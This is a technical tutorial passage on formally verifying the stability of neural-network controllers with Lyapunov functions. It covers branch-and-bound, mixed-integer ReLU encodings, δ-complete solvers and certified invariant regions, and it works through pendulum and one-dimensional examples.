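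The lines for an operation depend on the range of its input, so the verifier must find that range first. It can do this by running the same backward calculation on the part of the graph that ends at that input. It repeats this for earlier nodes until it reaches the box, whose limits are given. A backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and according to Li and colleagues a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

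### Splitting the box: a worked example

Take a closed loop with one state variable and g(x) = 0.9x, so that the state shrinks by 10% at each step. Let V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, and let the box be the interval from 0.5 to 1. The violation is

F(x) = 0.81x² − 0.9x² = −0.09x²,

which is plainly negative. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately cannot see this. The largest value of 0.81x² is 0.81, at x = 1, and the smallest value of 0.9x² is 0.225, at x = 0.5. The bound on F is 0.81 − 0.225 = 0.585, which is positive and therefore inconclusive.

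On a smaller interval from a to b, the bound is 0.81b² − 0.9a², which proves the condition only if b/a is at most √(0.9/0.81), or about 1.054. Branch-and-bound halves every interval that fails until all of them pass. All the intervals of width 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 fail. Of the 16 intervals of width 1/32, 13 pass and the three nearest to 0.5 fail. Halving those three gives six that pass, so the proof ends with 19 intervals after 37 bound calculations, including the failures. Halving the intervals that had already passed as well would have produced 32 intervals.

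Linear bounds do much better on the same problem. Between 0.5 and 1, x² lies below the line 1.5x − 0.5, which joins the ends of the curve, and above the line 1.5x − 0.5625, which touches it at 0.75. Then

F(x) ≤ 0.81 (1.5x − 0.5) − 0.9 (1.5x − 0.5625) = −0.135x + 0.10125.

The largest value, at x = 0.5, is about 0.034 instead of 0.585. Moving the tangent point to 0.675 lowers it to 0.005, which is still slightly too high. After one split, both halves pass with tangents at their midpoints. The verifier now needs two intervals instead of 19 because the error of the lines shrinks with the square of the interval width, while the error of the separate ranges shrinks only in proportion to the width.

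With more than one state variable, the verifier must also choose which side of the box to cut. It can cut the longest side, or the side with the largest value of |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), which is how much the linear bound changes from one end of that side to the other. The tutorial recommends the second rule over the first but notes that it does not always help.

The failed bound also suggests testing x = 0.5, where the linear bound was largest. The true violation there is −0.0225, so the counterexample is spurious. A positive value would have made it a real counterexample and ended the search. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples to choose the next split when the verifier splits on neurons. In the paper's example, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from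 −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the inputs are 8 and 0, and the upper lines overshoot the true outputs by 1 and 2. Splitting the neuron with the narrower range therefore removes the larger error.

The counterexample search continues during branch-and-bound, since a violation is often easier to find in a small box. The order in which the verifier visits the boxes matters if the condition is false. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first visit the subproblems most likely to contain a violation. They report speedups of up to 80 times on image classifiers, with the largest gains on false properties. Order can save little time when the property is true, because a proof must cover every subproblem.

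A stability condition usually combines several inequalities. When they are joined by "and", the verifier proves each one separately. When they are alternatives, as in "V(x) is at least ρ, or V decreases", the verifier accepts a box if one alternative holds throughout it. It may therefore have to split a box even when the bounds are exact and the condition holds at every state in the box, because some states may satisfy only the first alternative and the others only the second.

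### Exact encodings of ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed. A verifier can therefore split on neurons instead of on the state, treating positive and negative input as separate subproblems. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes how this search ends. When a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, meaning none whose input could still take either sign, it contains no approximation, so a bound that still fails yields a real counterexample. There are finitely many sign patterns, so the search always finishes, and the verifier is complete without qualification for networks made only of ReLUs and linear layers.

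A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or up to 4.3 billion for the 32 neurons of the pendulum controller described earlier. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, cite the proof that verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

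Verifying a small controller can be much easier than the worst case. The pendulum has two state variables, and eight lines cut a plane into at most 37 pieces, so each layer of eight neurons divides each existing piece into at most 37. Four layers can therefore produce at most 37⁴ sign patterns, about 1.9 million. Splitting the state space also works better with two variables than with the thousands of pixels in an image classifier's input.

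Another option is to hand the network to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer program, the kind of problem that Dai and colleagues solved at every training iteration. Ledesma Martin and Pauli encode an unstable neuron with input p, output z, a helper variable s and a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

p = z − s

0 ≤ z ≤ u a

0 ≤ s ≤ −ℓ (1 − a).

If a = 1, the last line forces s to be 0, so z = p. If a = 0, the second line forces z to be 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU. The solver then maximises the violation subject to all the constraints, also using branch-and-bound. It lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and splits on an a that isn't 0 or 1 in the solution. Relaxing a in this way gives the same linear upper bound on z, u(p − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), as linear bound propagation.

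The solver can also reuse a result from one branch in others. Suppose it has proved the property when neurons 1 and 3 both have negative inputs. Zhou and colleagues then add the constraint a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, which rules out that combination in the rest of the search. This tightens the bounds in branches that have not yet split on either neuron.

The limits ℓ and u must be valid, or the encoding is unsound. If a neuron's input can reach 12 but the encoding sets u = 10, the second constraint excludes every state where the input exceeds 10, and the solver will miss any violation there. Wu and colleagues compute the limits by interval bound propagation rather than choosing some very large number, because a neural V has no natural scale. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant gives another Lyapunov function.

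### Completeness for smooth functions

Splitting cannot make the plant model exactly linear, because the pendulum's sine stays curved on every piece, so some approximation error always remains. The obstacle extends beyond this algorithm. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, recall that whether a formula over the real numbers has a solution is undecidable once sine is allowed, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case. They conclude that solvers based on numerical calculation cannot meet the usual definition of completeness.

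How much branch-and-bound can achieve depends on the margin, the amount by which the condition holds at its tightest point. Varying only κ in the worked example shows this. V actually shrinks by 19% at each step, so the condition is true for κ up to 0.19. Bounding the two terms separately gives the following results.

| κ | Violation F(x) | Result on the interval from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.09x² | Proved with 19 intervals |
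| 0.18 | −0.01x² | Proved with 163 intervals |
| 0.19 | 0 | True, but the search never ends |
| 0.20 | 0.01x² | False, and any state is a counterexample |

If the margin is positive, splitting must end. On an interval of width w, the bound in the example exceeds the true maximum of F by 0.81(b² − a²), which is at most 1.62w. For κ = 0.1, F is never above −0.0225, so every interval narrower than 0.0225/1.62, or about 0.014, passes, and six rounds of halving are always enough. The same reasoning works for any continuous F whose bounds approach its true values as the boxes shrink. A larger κ is harder to verify because it leaves a smaller margin. At κ = 0.18, the margin is a ninth as large, so verification takes about nine times as many intervals.

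If F is positive at some state, the search must also end, provided that the verifier eventually visits every box and tests a state in each. A sound verifier can't pass a box that contains a violation, so it keeps splitting the box around that state. Because F is continuous, it is also positive at all nearby states. Once the box is small enough to contain only such states, any state the verifier tests in it is a counterexample.

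The search can run forever only if the margin is exactly zero. For κ = 0.19, an interval passes only if b/a is at most 1, which no interval of positive width satisfies. Linear bounds fail here too, although a person could settle the question immediately by cancelling the two terms. The search may still finish with a zero margin if the bounds happen to be exact at the critical state. Every decrease condition has zero margin at the equilibrium, where both sides are zero, so the interval in the example starts at 0.5 to avoid that point.

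*Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) gives a version of this result in mathematical logic. Its procedure always terminates at a given precision, but it may return both "true" and "false", meaning that it could not decide. If the statement is robustly true or false, so that small changes to its functions would not alter the answer, some finite precision gives a definite result. Otherwise the procedure may keep increasing the precision forever.

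Gao and colleagues avoid the endless search by weakening the question. They loosen each numerical constraint by a small positive number δ, so that x = 0, for example, becomes |x| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver answers either "unsat", which means that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that the loosened formula has one. If both are true, the solver may give either answer.

Their proof that such a solver can exist uses a grid. If the formula is f(x) = 0, with x in a bounded box and f a function like sine, one can compute a grid spacing fine enough that f at any point in the box differs by less than δ/4 from f at a nearby grid point. The solver then evaluates f at every grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true value there is below δ, so the loosened formula has a solution. If no computed value is that small, |f| is at least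 3δ/8 at every grid point and at least δ/8 everywhere, so f is never zero. The loosened problem is therefore decidable, and for formulas built from functions such as sine and exponentials it is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks.

The solver dReal, which Chang and colleagues placed inside their training loop, works on this principle. It uses intervals to prune parts of the box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is at least 2, then y² is at least 4 and x − y² is at most −2, so the solver can discard the upper half of y's range. When it can prune no further, it splits the box. If a box survives until its sides are shorter than a set length, the solver stops and returns "δ-sat", so it always terminates.

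dReal checks the negated Lyapunov condition, so "unsat" proves the condition exactly. "δ-sat" is weaker because the state returned with it may not actually violate the condition. In the worked example with κ = 0.1, F never rises above −0.0225. With δ = 0.001, even the loosened formula has no solution, so the solver must return "unsat". With δ = 0.05, it could return "δ-sat" even though the condition is true. With κ = 0.19, it could do so for any δ, but it would still terminate.

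Gao and colleagues defend these false alarms by arguing that a system that would become unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe in practice. This argument is weaker for stability, since a narrow failure of V to decrease may only mean that V is a poor certificate for a good controller.

dReal also records a logical proof of its answers, which, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), an interactive theorem prover can easily check. Speed is its weakness here. Wu and colleagues found that solvers of this kind scaled poorly on discrete-time neural controllers. For users who want the same kind of query on a graphics processor, alpha-beta-CROWN has an interface that accepts scripts written for dReal after a change to one import line.

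### An exact solver with an approximate plant

Mixed-integer solvers handle ReLU networks exactly, but they cannot take a sine as a constraint. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the box into cells and replace the plant in each cell with linear lower and upper bounds on the next state. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do the same, using alpha-beta-CROWN to compute the bounds. The solver considers every next state between the two bounds, including states the real plant would never reach, so the method is no longer complete. It is still sound, because the largest violation it finds is at least as large as the true one, and if it finds none, the real plant has none.

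The error depends on the cell. In the pendulum model, the sine contributes 0.981 sin θ to the next velocity. For θ between 0 and 1 radian, the line joining the ends of the sine curve and the tangent at the midpoint are up to 0.077 apart, so the relaxed plant leaves the next velocity uncertain by up to 0.075 radians per second. Splitting the cell in half reduces the largest uncertainty to about 0.023.

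The worked example shows how such an error can make an exact solver report a false violation. Suppose the solver is given only the bound that the next state lies within 0.06 of 0.9x. The largest violation on the interval from 0.5 to 1 is then 0.036, at x = 0.6. The bound allows a next state of 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 there, so the relaxed plant can stay in place and V does not decrease. The real plant moves to 0.54, which satisfies the condition. More computing time on the same cell would not change the result, because the solver has already solved the relaxed problem exactly.

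Smaller cells would let the proof succeed. If halving the cell cuts the error to about a quarter, as is typical for smooth functions, the next state lies within 0.015 of 0.9x, and the largest violation falls to about −0.009. Wu and colleagues' verifier splits cells automatically. When the solver returns a counterexample, the verifier tests it on the true plant, and if it is spurious, splits the cell and computes new bounds. Enough splitting proves any condition that holds with a positive margin.

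A verifier with a fixed set of cells cannot recover in this way. Ledesma Martin and Pauli reuse Wu and colleagues' cells and prove the condition if the relaxed violation is negative in every cell. They enlarge a certified region ring by ring. When a ring fails, it may contain a real violation, or the condition may hold throughout it with a margin smaller than the error in the plant's linear bounds. Checking the condition on the true plant at the state the solver returns would show whether that particular violation is real.

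## From the verifier's answer to a certified region

A "verified" answer applies to a box of states, because the verifier computes its bounds from a lower and an upper limit on each state variable. Lyapunov's theorem requires the decrease to hold on an invariant set. The invariant set obtained from V has a curved boundary, V(x) = ρ, which moves whenever training changes V. In their alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues call the mismatch between the box and this set a central challenge in applying the verifier to control.

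Proving that V decreases everywhere in a box does not make the box a certified region, because a trajectory may leave the box and reach unchecked states, as it can at the corner of the pendulum's box. Dai and colleagues point this out about their own verified boxes.

### The two-step method

Dai and colleagues get from the box B to an invariant set in two steps. They first prove the decrease condition at every state in B. They then compute the lowest value of V on the boundary of B, use it as the threshold ρ, and take the states in B where V is below ρ as the invariant set. This is the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box, since any higher threshold would include a point on the boundary. Both steps are mixed-integer programs.

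*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a linear plant, using the optimal cost of a predictive-control problem as V. Near the target, the sublevel sets of this cost are ellipsoids, and the certified region is the largest one inside the verified set.

The first of the method's two faults is that it requires a decrease at states outside the region it certifies. If the sublevel set is round and the box is square, the proof must also cover the corners of the box. According to the tutorial, this makes verification likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

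With a weak motor, the demand can be impossible to meet. The pendulum from Yang and colleagues whose motor can supply only one third of gravity's maximum torque has a box that extends to tilts of 72 degrees. Suppose the rod is at rest and the controller's estimate of the state is exact. At a tilt of 30 degrees, gravity's torque exceeds the motor's maximum, so any continuous controller that lifts the rod from small tilts must have a balance point between those tilts and 30 degrees. The state does not move at that point, so V cannot decrease there. Therefore, no continuous controller can pass the two-step method on this box with any V, however well it recovers the rod from smaller tilts.

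The other fault arises in discrete time, where the state moves in jumps. The decrease condition limits V at the next state but not where that state lies. If V also falls below ρ somewhere outside B, a state can jump over the boundary and land there, where nobody has checked the decrease condition. Yang and colleagues therefore object that the two-step method does not guarantee an invariant set.

This gap is narrow in practice. A quadratic V rises along every straight line away from the target, so if V is at least ρ on the whole boundary of the box, it is above ρ everywhere outside the box.

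With a neural V, the connected part of the set that contains the target is still safe as long as g is continuous. Any x in this part can be reached from the target by a continuous path that stays inside it. As a starting state moves along this path, its successor also starts at the target and moves continuously, and V at the successor stays below ρ. The successor therefore cannot cross the boundary of the box, where V is at least ρ. A state can jump out of the box only from a separate pocket of the set, around another low point of V, or when the plant model is discontinuous.

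Some two-step methods had also closed the gap before Yang and colleagues raised it. Wu and colleagues bound how far from the target any state in B can land after one step. They then minimise V over the shell between the box and that distance, rather than over the boundary alone. A successor with V below this minimum cannot be in the shell, so it must be in the box. This may lower the threshold, because the minimum is taken over more states. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) defines V on a wider domain that contains every successor of a state in the region of interest, and takes the largest sublevel set of V inside that region.

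### A condition that a box can carry

Yang and colleagues replace the two steps with a single condition, the one behind the training loss described earlier. At every x in B,

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

The certified region is the part of the sublevel set that lies in the box,

S = { x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ }.

To prove that S is invariant, take any x in S. Since V(x) is below ρ, the first alternative is false, so the second must hold. The next state g(x) is therefore in B, and V has decreased, so it is still below ρ. So g(x) is in S too. S is bounded because B is, so the earlier convergence proof applies and every trajectory that starts in S converges to the target.

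The verifier checks the reformulated condition over the whole box B, and the result is exactly as strong as a check on the curved set S. If V decreases by the required factor throughout S and no step from S leaves B, then the condition holds at every state in B, because the remaining states satisfy it by having V(x) ≥ ρ.

For the verifier, the condition has to be a list of clauses joined by "and", each consisting of alternatives joined by "or". Membership of a box in two dimensions takes four inequalities, so the pendulum needs five clauses:

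- V decreases by the required factor, or V(x) ≥ ρ.
- The next angle is at most 12, or V(x) ≥ ρ.
- The next angle is at least −12, or V(x) ≥ ρ.
- The next velocity is at most 12, or V(x) ≥ ρ.
- The next velocity is at least −12, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

If the bounds show that V is at least ρ throughout a small box, all five clauses hold there, regardless of the controller and the plant. Ruling out these boxes still takes time, so Yang and colleagues recommend a region of interest that S mostly fills rather than a large one in which S is small.

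The clauses about the next angle limit the shape of S near the sides of the box. The next angle, θ + 0.05 ω, exceeds 12 in a triangle of states with corners at (12, 0), (12, 12) and (11.4, 12), so V must be at least ρ throughout that triangle. S can reach the side θ = 12 only where ω is negative and the rod is already turning back.

A "verified" answer also has to come with the threshold ρ and some measure of the size of S because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network can satisfy the condition trivially by making V so large that almost no state falls below ρ.

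### From a disc to a square

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a plant simple enough to check by hand. The state is a point in the plane, the command moves it, and the controller always pushes towards the origin:

next x = x + 0.1 u, with u = −x, so g(x) = 0.9 x.

Let V(x) = x₁² + x₂², κ = 0.1, and B be the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. One step multiplies V by 0.81, which is below the required limit of 1 − κ = 0.9. The step also moves the point closer to the origin, so the point stays in the square. All states in B therefore converge to the origin.

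The two-step method cannot certify all of them. On the boundary of the square, V is lowest at the middle of each side, where it equals 1, so the certified region is the disc of radius 1, with area π (about 3.14). Under Yang and colleagues' condition, the second alternative holds everywhere in the square, so any threshold is valid. With ρ = 1.5, S is the part of a disc of radius 1.22 that lies inside the square, and its area is 3.85. Once ρ exceeds 2, the value of V at the corners, S is the whole square, with area 4.

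The gain of 27% grows quickly with the number of state variables, because a ball fills less and less of the cube around it. With six state variables, the cube has about 12 times the volume of the ball, and with 12 it has about 3,000 times the volume.

These ratios come from combining a round V with a square box. If V were the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, its sublevel sets would be squares, and the two-step method would certify everything inside B. A trained V lies between these cases. When Yang and colleagues re-verified the pendulum and path-tracking networks of Wu and colleagues, the new regions met the box along stretches of its sides, while the two-step regions could touch the boundary only at a point.

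### Finding the largest threshold

If the condition holds for one threshold, it holds for every lower one, because lowering ρ makes V(x) ≥ ρ easier to satisfy and does not affect the other alternative. We call a state in B bad if V fails to decrease by the required factor there or if the next state leaves the box. The condition is false exactly when some bad state has V below ρ, so the largest valid threshold is the lowest value that V takes, or approaches, on the bad states.

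Nobody knows the bad states in advance, so Yang and colleagues search for the threshold by bisection, starting from an estimate made in training. If the verifier proves the condition at that value, they multiply the threshold by a fixed factor until verification fails. If not, they divide it by the factor until verification succeeds. They then test the midpoint between the highest success and the lowest failure, and repeat until the two are close enough.

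Suppose that V is 1.3 at the lowest bad state, the estimate is 1 and the factor is 1.5. The runs go as follows.

| Run | Threshold tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Verified |
| 2 | 1.5 | Failed |
| 3 | 1.25 | Verified |
| 4 | 1.375 | Failed |
| 5 | 1.3125 | Failed |
| 6 | 1.28125 | Verified |

Runs at thresholds just below the true limit tend to be slow, because small margins require many splits. At a threshold of 1.28125, for example, the lowest bad state satisfies the condition by only about 0.02. If a run times out, the search has to treat "unknown" as a failure, so it may stop short of the largest valid threshold. The result is still sound, because the final threshold comes from a run that finished with a proof.

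For the plant in the square, the condition holds for every threshold, so a search that raises ρ until a run fails would never end. The search can stop once ρ exceeds the largest value of V in the box, because S cannot grow any larger.

Bisection discards most of its work because each run starts again from the whole box, even though a small box that passed at one threshold also passes at every lower one. In their 2025 work on two-stage training, Li and colleagues use this fact to adjust the threshold within a single run.

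Their V takes values between 0 and 1, and the run starts with a deliberately high upper threshold c₂. A lower threshold c₁ cuts out a small set around the target. The verifier bounds V and its slope on a batch of small boxes and sets aside those that pass. It then searches the remaining box with the worst bound for a real violation. If it finds one near the upper threshold, say at V = 0.95, it lowers c₂ to just under 0.95. It then splits the boxes that failed and continues. The run ends with a proof when no boxes are left, or with a failure if the two thresholds meet.

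Thresholds change only in response to real counterexamples, so loose bounds alone never weaken the claim. The rule for choosing which threshold to move is cruder, since it picks whichever is closer to the value of V at the counterexample. With thresholds of 0 and 1, a violation at V = 0.3 would raise the lower threshold, and the proof would then show only that trajectories reach the set where V is at most about 0.3.

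The code that Li and colleagues released gives thresholds of 0.0106 and 0.989 for one controller of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. According to its documentation, a user with no estimates can start from 0 and 1. Li and colleagues report verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, but that comparison also changes the verifier, so it does not show how much of the speedup comes from the moving thresholds.

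### The boundary in continuous time

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the box only by passing through its boundary. If the whole sublevel set lies inside the box, a trajectory that starts in the set stays there because V decreases along it. If a side of the box cuts off part of the sublevel set, the trajectory can leave through that side while V is still decreasing.

Li and colleagues therefore add a condition on the part of the boundary that lies within the sublevel set. At every such state,

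f(x) · n(x) < 0,

where n(x) is the vector of length one that points straight out of the box. The product is the speed at which the state moves outwards, so the condition means that the flow points inwards.

For the pendulum, the outward speed on the side θ = 12 is ω, so ω must be negative wherever the certified region reaches that side. The discrete-time condition imposed the same restriction. On the side ω = 12, the acceleration must be negative. Friction contributes about −32 radians per second squared and gravity at most 19.6, so the acceleration is negative whenever the motor's torque is below about 0.46 newton-metres.

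If a trajectory were about to leave the region for the first time, its state would be either on a side of the box or at a point inside the box where V = c₂. It cannot leave through a side, because the flow there points inwards, or through the surface V = c₂, because V would have to rise and the decrease condition makes it fall. The trajectory therefore stays in the region.

The tutorial states the boundary condition with ≤ instead of <, which also allows motion parallel to the side. The argument above needs the strict inequality, because a trajectory moving parallel to a side could still curve outwards.

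Checking the boundary adds little difficulty in principle. Each side of a box is itself a box with one coordinate fixed, so the verifier can bound the outward speed there as usual. The pendulum's box has four sides, and the box for a planar quadrotor with six state variables has 12. As before, the verifier can accept any part of a side where V is above the threshold without bounding the flow there.

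### When the controller cannot measure the whole state

So far the controller has known the exact state. In output feedback, it receives only a measurement y = h(x), such as the pendulum's angle without its velocity, and an observer maintains an estimate x̂ of the full state. Yang and colleagues update the estimate by

next x̂ = f(x̂, u) + φ_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0),

where f(x̂, u) is the plant model's prediction from the estimate and φ_obs is a neural network. The difference y − h(x̂) compares the actual measurement with the one that the estimate implies. If the estimate is exact, the difference is zero, the two network terms cancel, and the next estimate is exact as well.

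For a linear plant, engineers can design the optimal controller and the observer separately and then connect them. This does not generally work for nonlinear plants. A controller that is stable with exact measurements may push the plant out of its region of attraction while the observer's estimate is still poor, so a proof for the controller alone would not cover the combined system.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the estimation error e = x̂ − x to the state. The pair (x, e) is then the state of a single closed loop, whose target is x = x\* and e = 0. Given x and e, the model determines the measurement, the estimate, the command, the next state of the plant and the next error. This again gives a function g from one state to the next, so the condition on the box and its proof apply without change. V is now a function of both x and e, and it must decrease along the combined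 motion, though the error may temporarily grow.

The pendulum's closed loop has four variables in this form. The box allows angles up to 72 degrees from upright and errors of up to 18 degrees in the estimated angle, and it also limits the velocity and the error in its estimate. The controller receives the raw measurement as well as the estimate, so it can respond differently to two true states that have the same estimate.

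A certified starting state is now a pair, so the same tilt may be certified with a good initial estimate but not with a poor one. An engineer who switches the controller on knows x̂ but not x, so they cannot compute V for the actual pair. To use the certificate, they need a limit on the initial error and must check that every pair consistent with x̂ and that limit lies in S.

The proof also depends on the sensor model h. For the planar quadrotor with six lidar rays, h divides the height by the cosine of each ray's angle and clamps the result between 0 and 5 metres. The proof assumes that the measurements are exact and no disturbance acts on the plant, so the only uncertainty is in the initial state and estimate.

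### The exact guarantee

Suppose that the verifier has proved the condition of Yang and colleagues for a closed loop g, a box B, a rate κ and a threshold ρ, with a continuous V that is zero at x\* and positive elsewhere. Leaving aside the immediate neighbourhood of the target, where verification needs special treatment, the guarantee is this: for every x₀ in B with V(x₀) < ρ, the sequence xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ) stays in S, satisfies

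V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀)

at every step t, and converges to x\*.

The guarantee covers only starting states in B with V(x) < ρ. A state outside B is not covered even if V(x) < ρ, because the verifier never examined it. States in B with V(x) ≥ ρ are not covered either, and they may or may not converge.

The rate applies to V, so a user who cares about distance has to convert it. For the quadratic V used earlier for the pendulum, V(x) = (θ + 0.04 ω)² + (θ + 0.8 ω)², the value of V always lies between 0.24 and 2.40 times the squared distance θ² + ω². The guarantee therefore becomes

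distance after t steps ≤ 3.16 × (1 − κ)^(t/2) × initial distance.

With κ = 0.1, the distance is guaranteed to fall below 1% of its initial value only after 110 steps, or 5.5 seconds, compared with 44 steps for V. The factor of 3.16 also allows the distance to rise at first, as it did when the rod started at rest at 0.1 radians.

In continuous time, the 2025 version by Li and colleagues requires only a negative slope between the two thresholds. This condition guarantees that trajectories enter the small set around the target in finite time but does not specify a rate.

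The guarantee applies only to the model the verifier received. For the pendulum, changing the mass, the time step, the sensor or a single controller weight produces a different g, which needs its own proof.

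## The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

The decrease condition is hardest to prove near the target. At the target, V(x) and V(g(x)) are both zero, so V cannot decrease. Close to it, V decreases by so little that the error in even a slightly loose bound is larger than the decrease.

### Ever smaller boxes

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with g(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the margin falls from 0.0225 at x = 0.5 to 9 millionths at x = 0.01 and 0.09 millionths at x = 0.001. A verifier whose bounds were always one millionth too high would fail at every state within 0.0033 of the target.

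Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but here the boxes must shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. A verifier that bounds the two terms of F separately can verify the interval from a to b only if b/a is at most 1.054. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 therefore takes at least 88 intervals, because 1.054 must be raised to the 88th power to exceed 100. Each tenfold reduction in the lower limit adds about 44 intervals, so starting from 0.001 takes at least 132 and starting from one millionth takes at least 263.

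The count grows slowly, so the verifier can get as close to zero as its user likes, but it can never finish. On the interval from 0 to b, the largest value of 0.81x² is 0.81b² and the smallest value of 0.9x² is 0. The upper bound on F is then 0.81b², which is positive for every b. Linear bounds fail too. They bound x² from above by the line bx and from below by the tangent 2dx − d² at some point d. The resulting upper bound on F is 0.9d² at x = 0, which is positive unless d = 0. If d = 0, the bound is 0.81b² at x = b, which is also positive.

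Other forms of V can do better. With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05, everything is linear between 0 and b, so linear bound propagation gives F exactly, as −0.05x, and the box passes even with the equilibrium on its edge. The interval from −b to b still fails because x changes sign inside it. Yang and colleagues, whose neural V contains absolute values, changed their verifier to favour splits at the equilibrium. With curved plant dynamics, however, a box with the equilibrium on its edge passes only if the verifier's linear bounds happen to meet there. According to Li and colleagues, Yang's group also excluded a small rectangle around the origin from the check.

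### What an excluded neighbourhood leaves unproved

The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball or box around the equilibrium, as Chang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. This makes the proof possible but weakens the conclusion.

A closed loop is practically stable if its trajectories reach a small set around the target in finite time and stay there. Asymptotic stability requires them to converge to the target itself. A pendulum that sways by a tenth of a degree forever can be practically stable, which is good enough for many machines, but it is not asymptotically stable.

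A small change to the example shows why the outer check cannot prove the stronger property. Let g(x) = 0.9x + 0.0003. V still drops by at least 10% at every state more than 0.0062 from zero, so the check succeeds if it excludes states within 0.01 of zero. Yet every trajectory converges to 0.003 rather than to zero, because 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.0003 = 0.003.

Even practical stability needs more than a check outside the excluded ball. Wu and colleagues require V to drop by more than a fixed amount ζ at each step outside the ball. Since V is positive there, the trajectory must enter the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. But the check doesn't cover steps that start inside the ball, so it leaves open what the trajectory does after entering.

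Even a good controller can take the state out of the box in one step. Under the linear controller that Wu and colleagues start from, a pendulum at θ = 0.01 and ω = 0.01 moves to θ = 0.0105 and ω = −0.0209, which lies outside the box of half-width 0.01. This is harmless because the quadratic V used earlier falls from 0.00043 to 0.00013. But a controller that behaved badly inside the box could send the state much further, perhaps out of the certified region, and the outer check would still succeed.

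Wu and colleagues close this gap with Lipschitz constants, which bound how much a function's output changes relative to a change in its input. If the command at the target is close enough to the correct one, a step from a ball of radius ε around the target ends within a fixed multiple of ε from the target. For the pendulum and its linear controller, the constants of the plant and the controller are about 3.18 and 2.95 when distance means the larger of |θ| and |ω|. Their product gives a bound of 9.4ε, although the true maximum is about 2.1ε. If V is below ρ at all states within the bound, the trajectory stays in a small sublevel set from then on and keeps returning to the ball.

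Wu and colleagues also prove that this final set becomes as small as desired as ε shrinks, but the same controller and V must pass the check again for each smaller ball, because one run of the verifier covers only one radius. Ledesma Martin and Pauli write that their check does not establish asymptotic stability, but their proposition about the certified region assumes that V decreases at every state except the origin, which the check does not prove.

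Proving that the state stays near the equilibrium is easier in continuous time, because the state cannot jump. A trajectory can leave the ball only through its surface, where V is at most some value M, and outside the ball V decreases along the trajectory. The trajectory therefore stays in the ball or in the set where V is at most M, provided that this set lies inside the certified region. For the pendulum's quadratic V, this set extends up to 3.16 times the radius of the ball.

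### Excluding a sublevel set

It is better to exclude a set that trajectories cannot leave. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues does this by checking only the shell between the lower threshold c₁ and the upper threshold c₂. Their theorem states that if this check succeeds and the inward-flow condition on the box also holds, both sublevel sets are invariant and every trajectory that starts in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time.

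The inner set is invariant because a trajectory that left it would have to raise V through the values just above c₁, where V always falls. Trajectories cross the shell in finite time because the slope of V is continuous and negative on this closed, bounded set, so it is at most −m for some positive m. The crossing therefore takes at most (c₂ − c₁)/m seconds. The shell has to include its inner surface, V = c₁, because otherwise the slope could be zero there and a trajectory might approach the surface forever without crossing it.

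The later tutorial by Li and colleagues requires the slope of V to be at most −κV, so V falls from c₂ to c₁ in at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. With thresholds of c₁ = 0.0106 and c₂ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1 per second, every trajectory would reach the lower threshold within about 45 seconds.

In discrete time the theorem fails because a state with V ≤ c₁ could jump across the shell. It holds if we also require that V(g(x)) ≤ c₁ wherever V(x) ≤ c₁. Unlike the decrease condition, this condition can hold with a positive margin at the target. In the example, setting c₁ = 0.0001 makes the excluded set the interval from −0.01 to 0.01. The largest value of 0.81x² there is 0.000081, which is below c₁, so a single box containing zero passes. Together with 88 intervals on each side, this box completes a proof of practical stability for every start between −1 and 1.

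Li and colleagues report that their excluded sets fill less than 0.1% of the certified region on every system, and 0.016% for the pendulum with the weaker of their two motors. The percentage is small partly because the certified region is very large. The pendulum's excluded set has an area of 0.17 in the plane of angle and velocity. A disc of that area has a radius of 0.23, or 13 degrees of tilt, so the theorem alone does not rule out the rod swaying visibly forever.

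Verifying even a very thin shell is useful. For the planar quadrotor, where a full proof was not feasible, Li and colleagues verified only the shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that trajectories starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set, but not that they get any closer to the target.

### Candidates that are zero at the target

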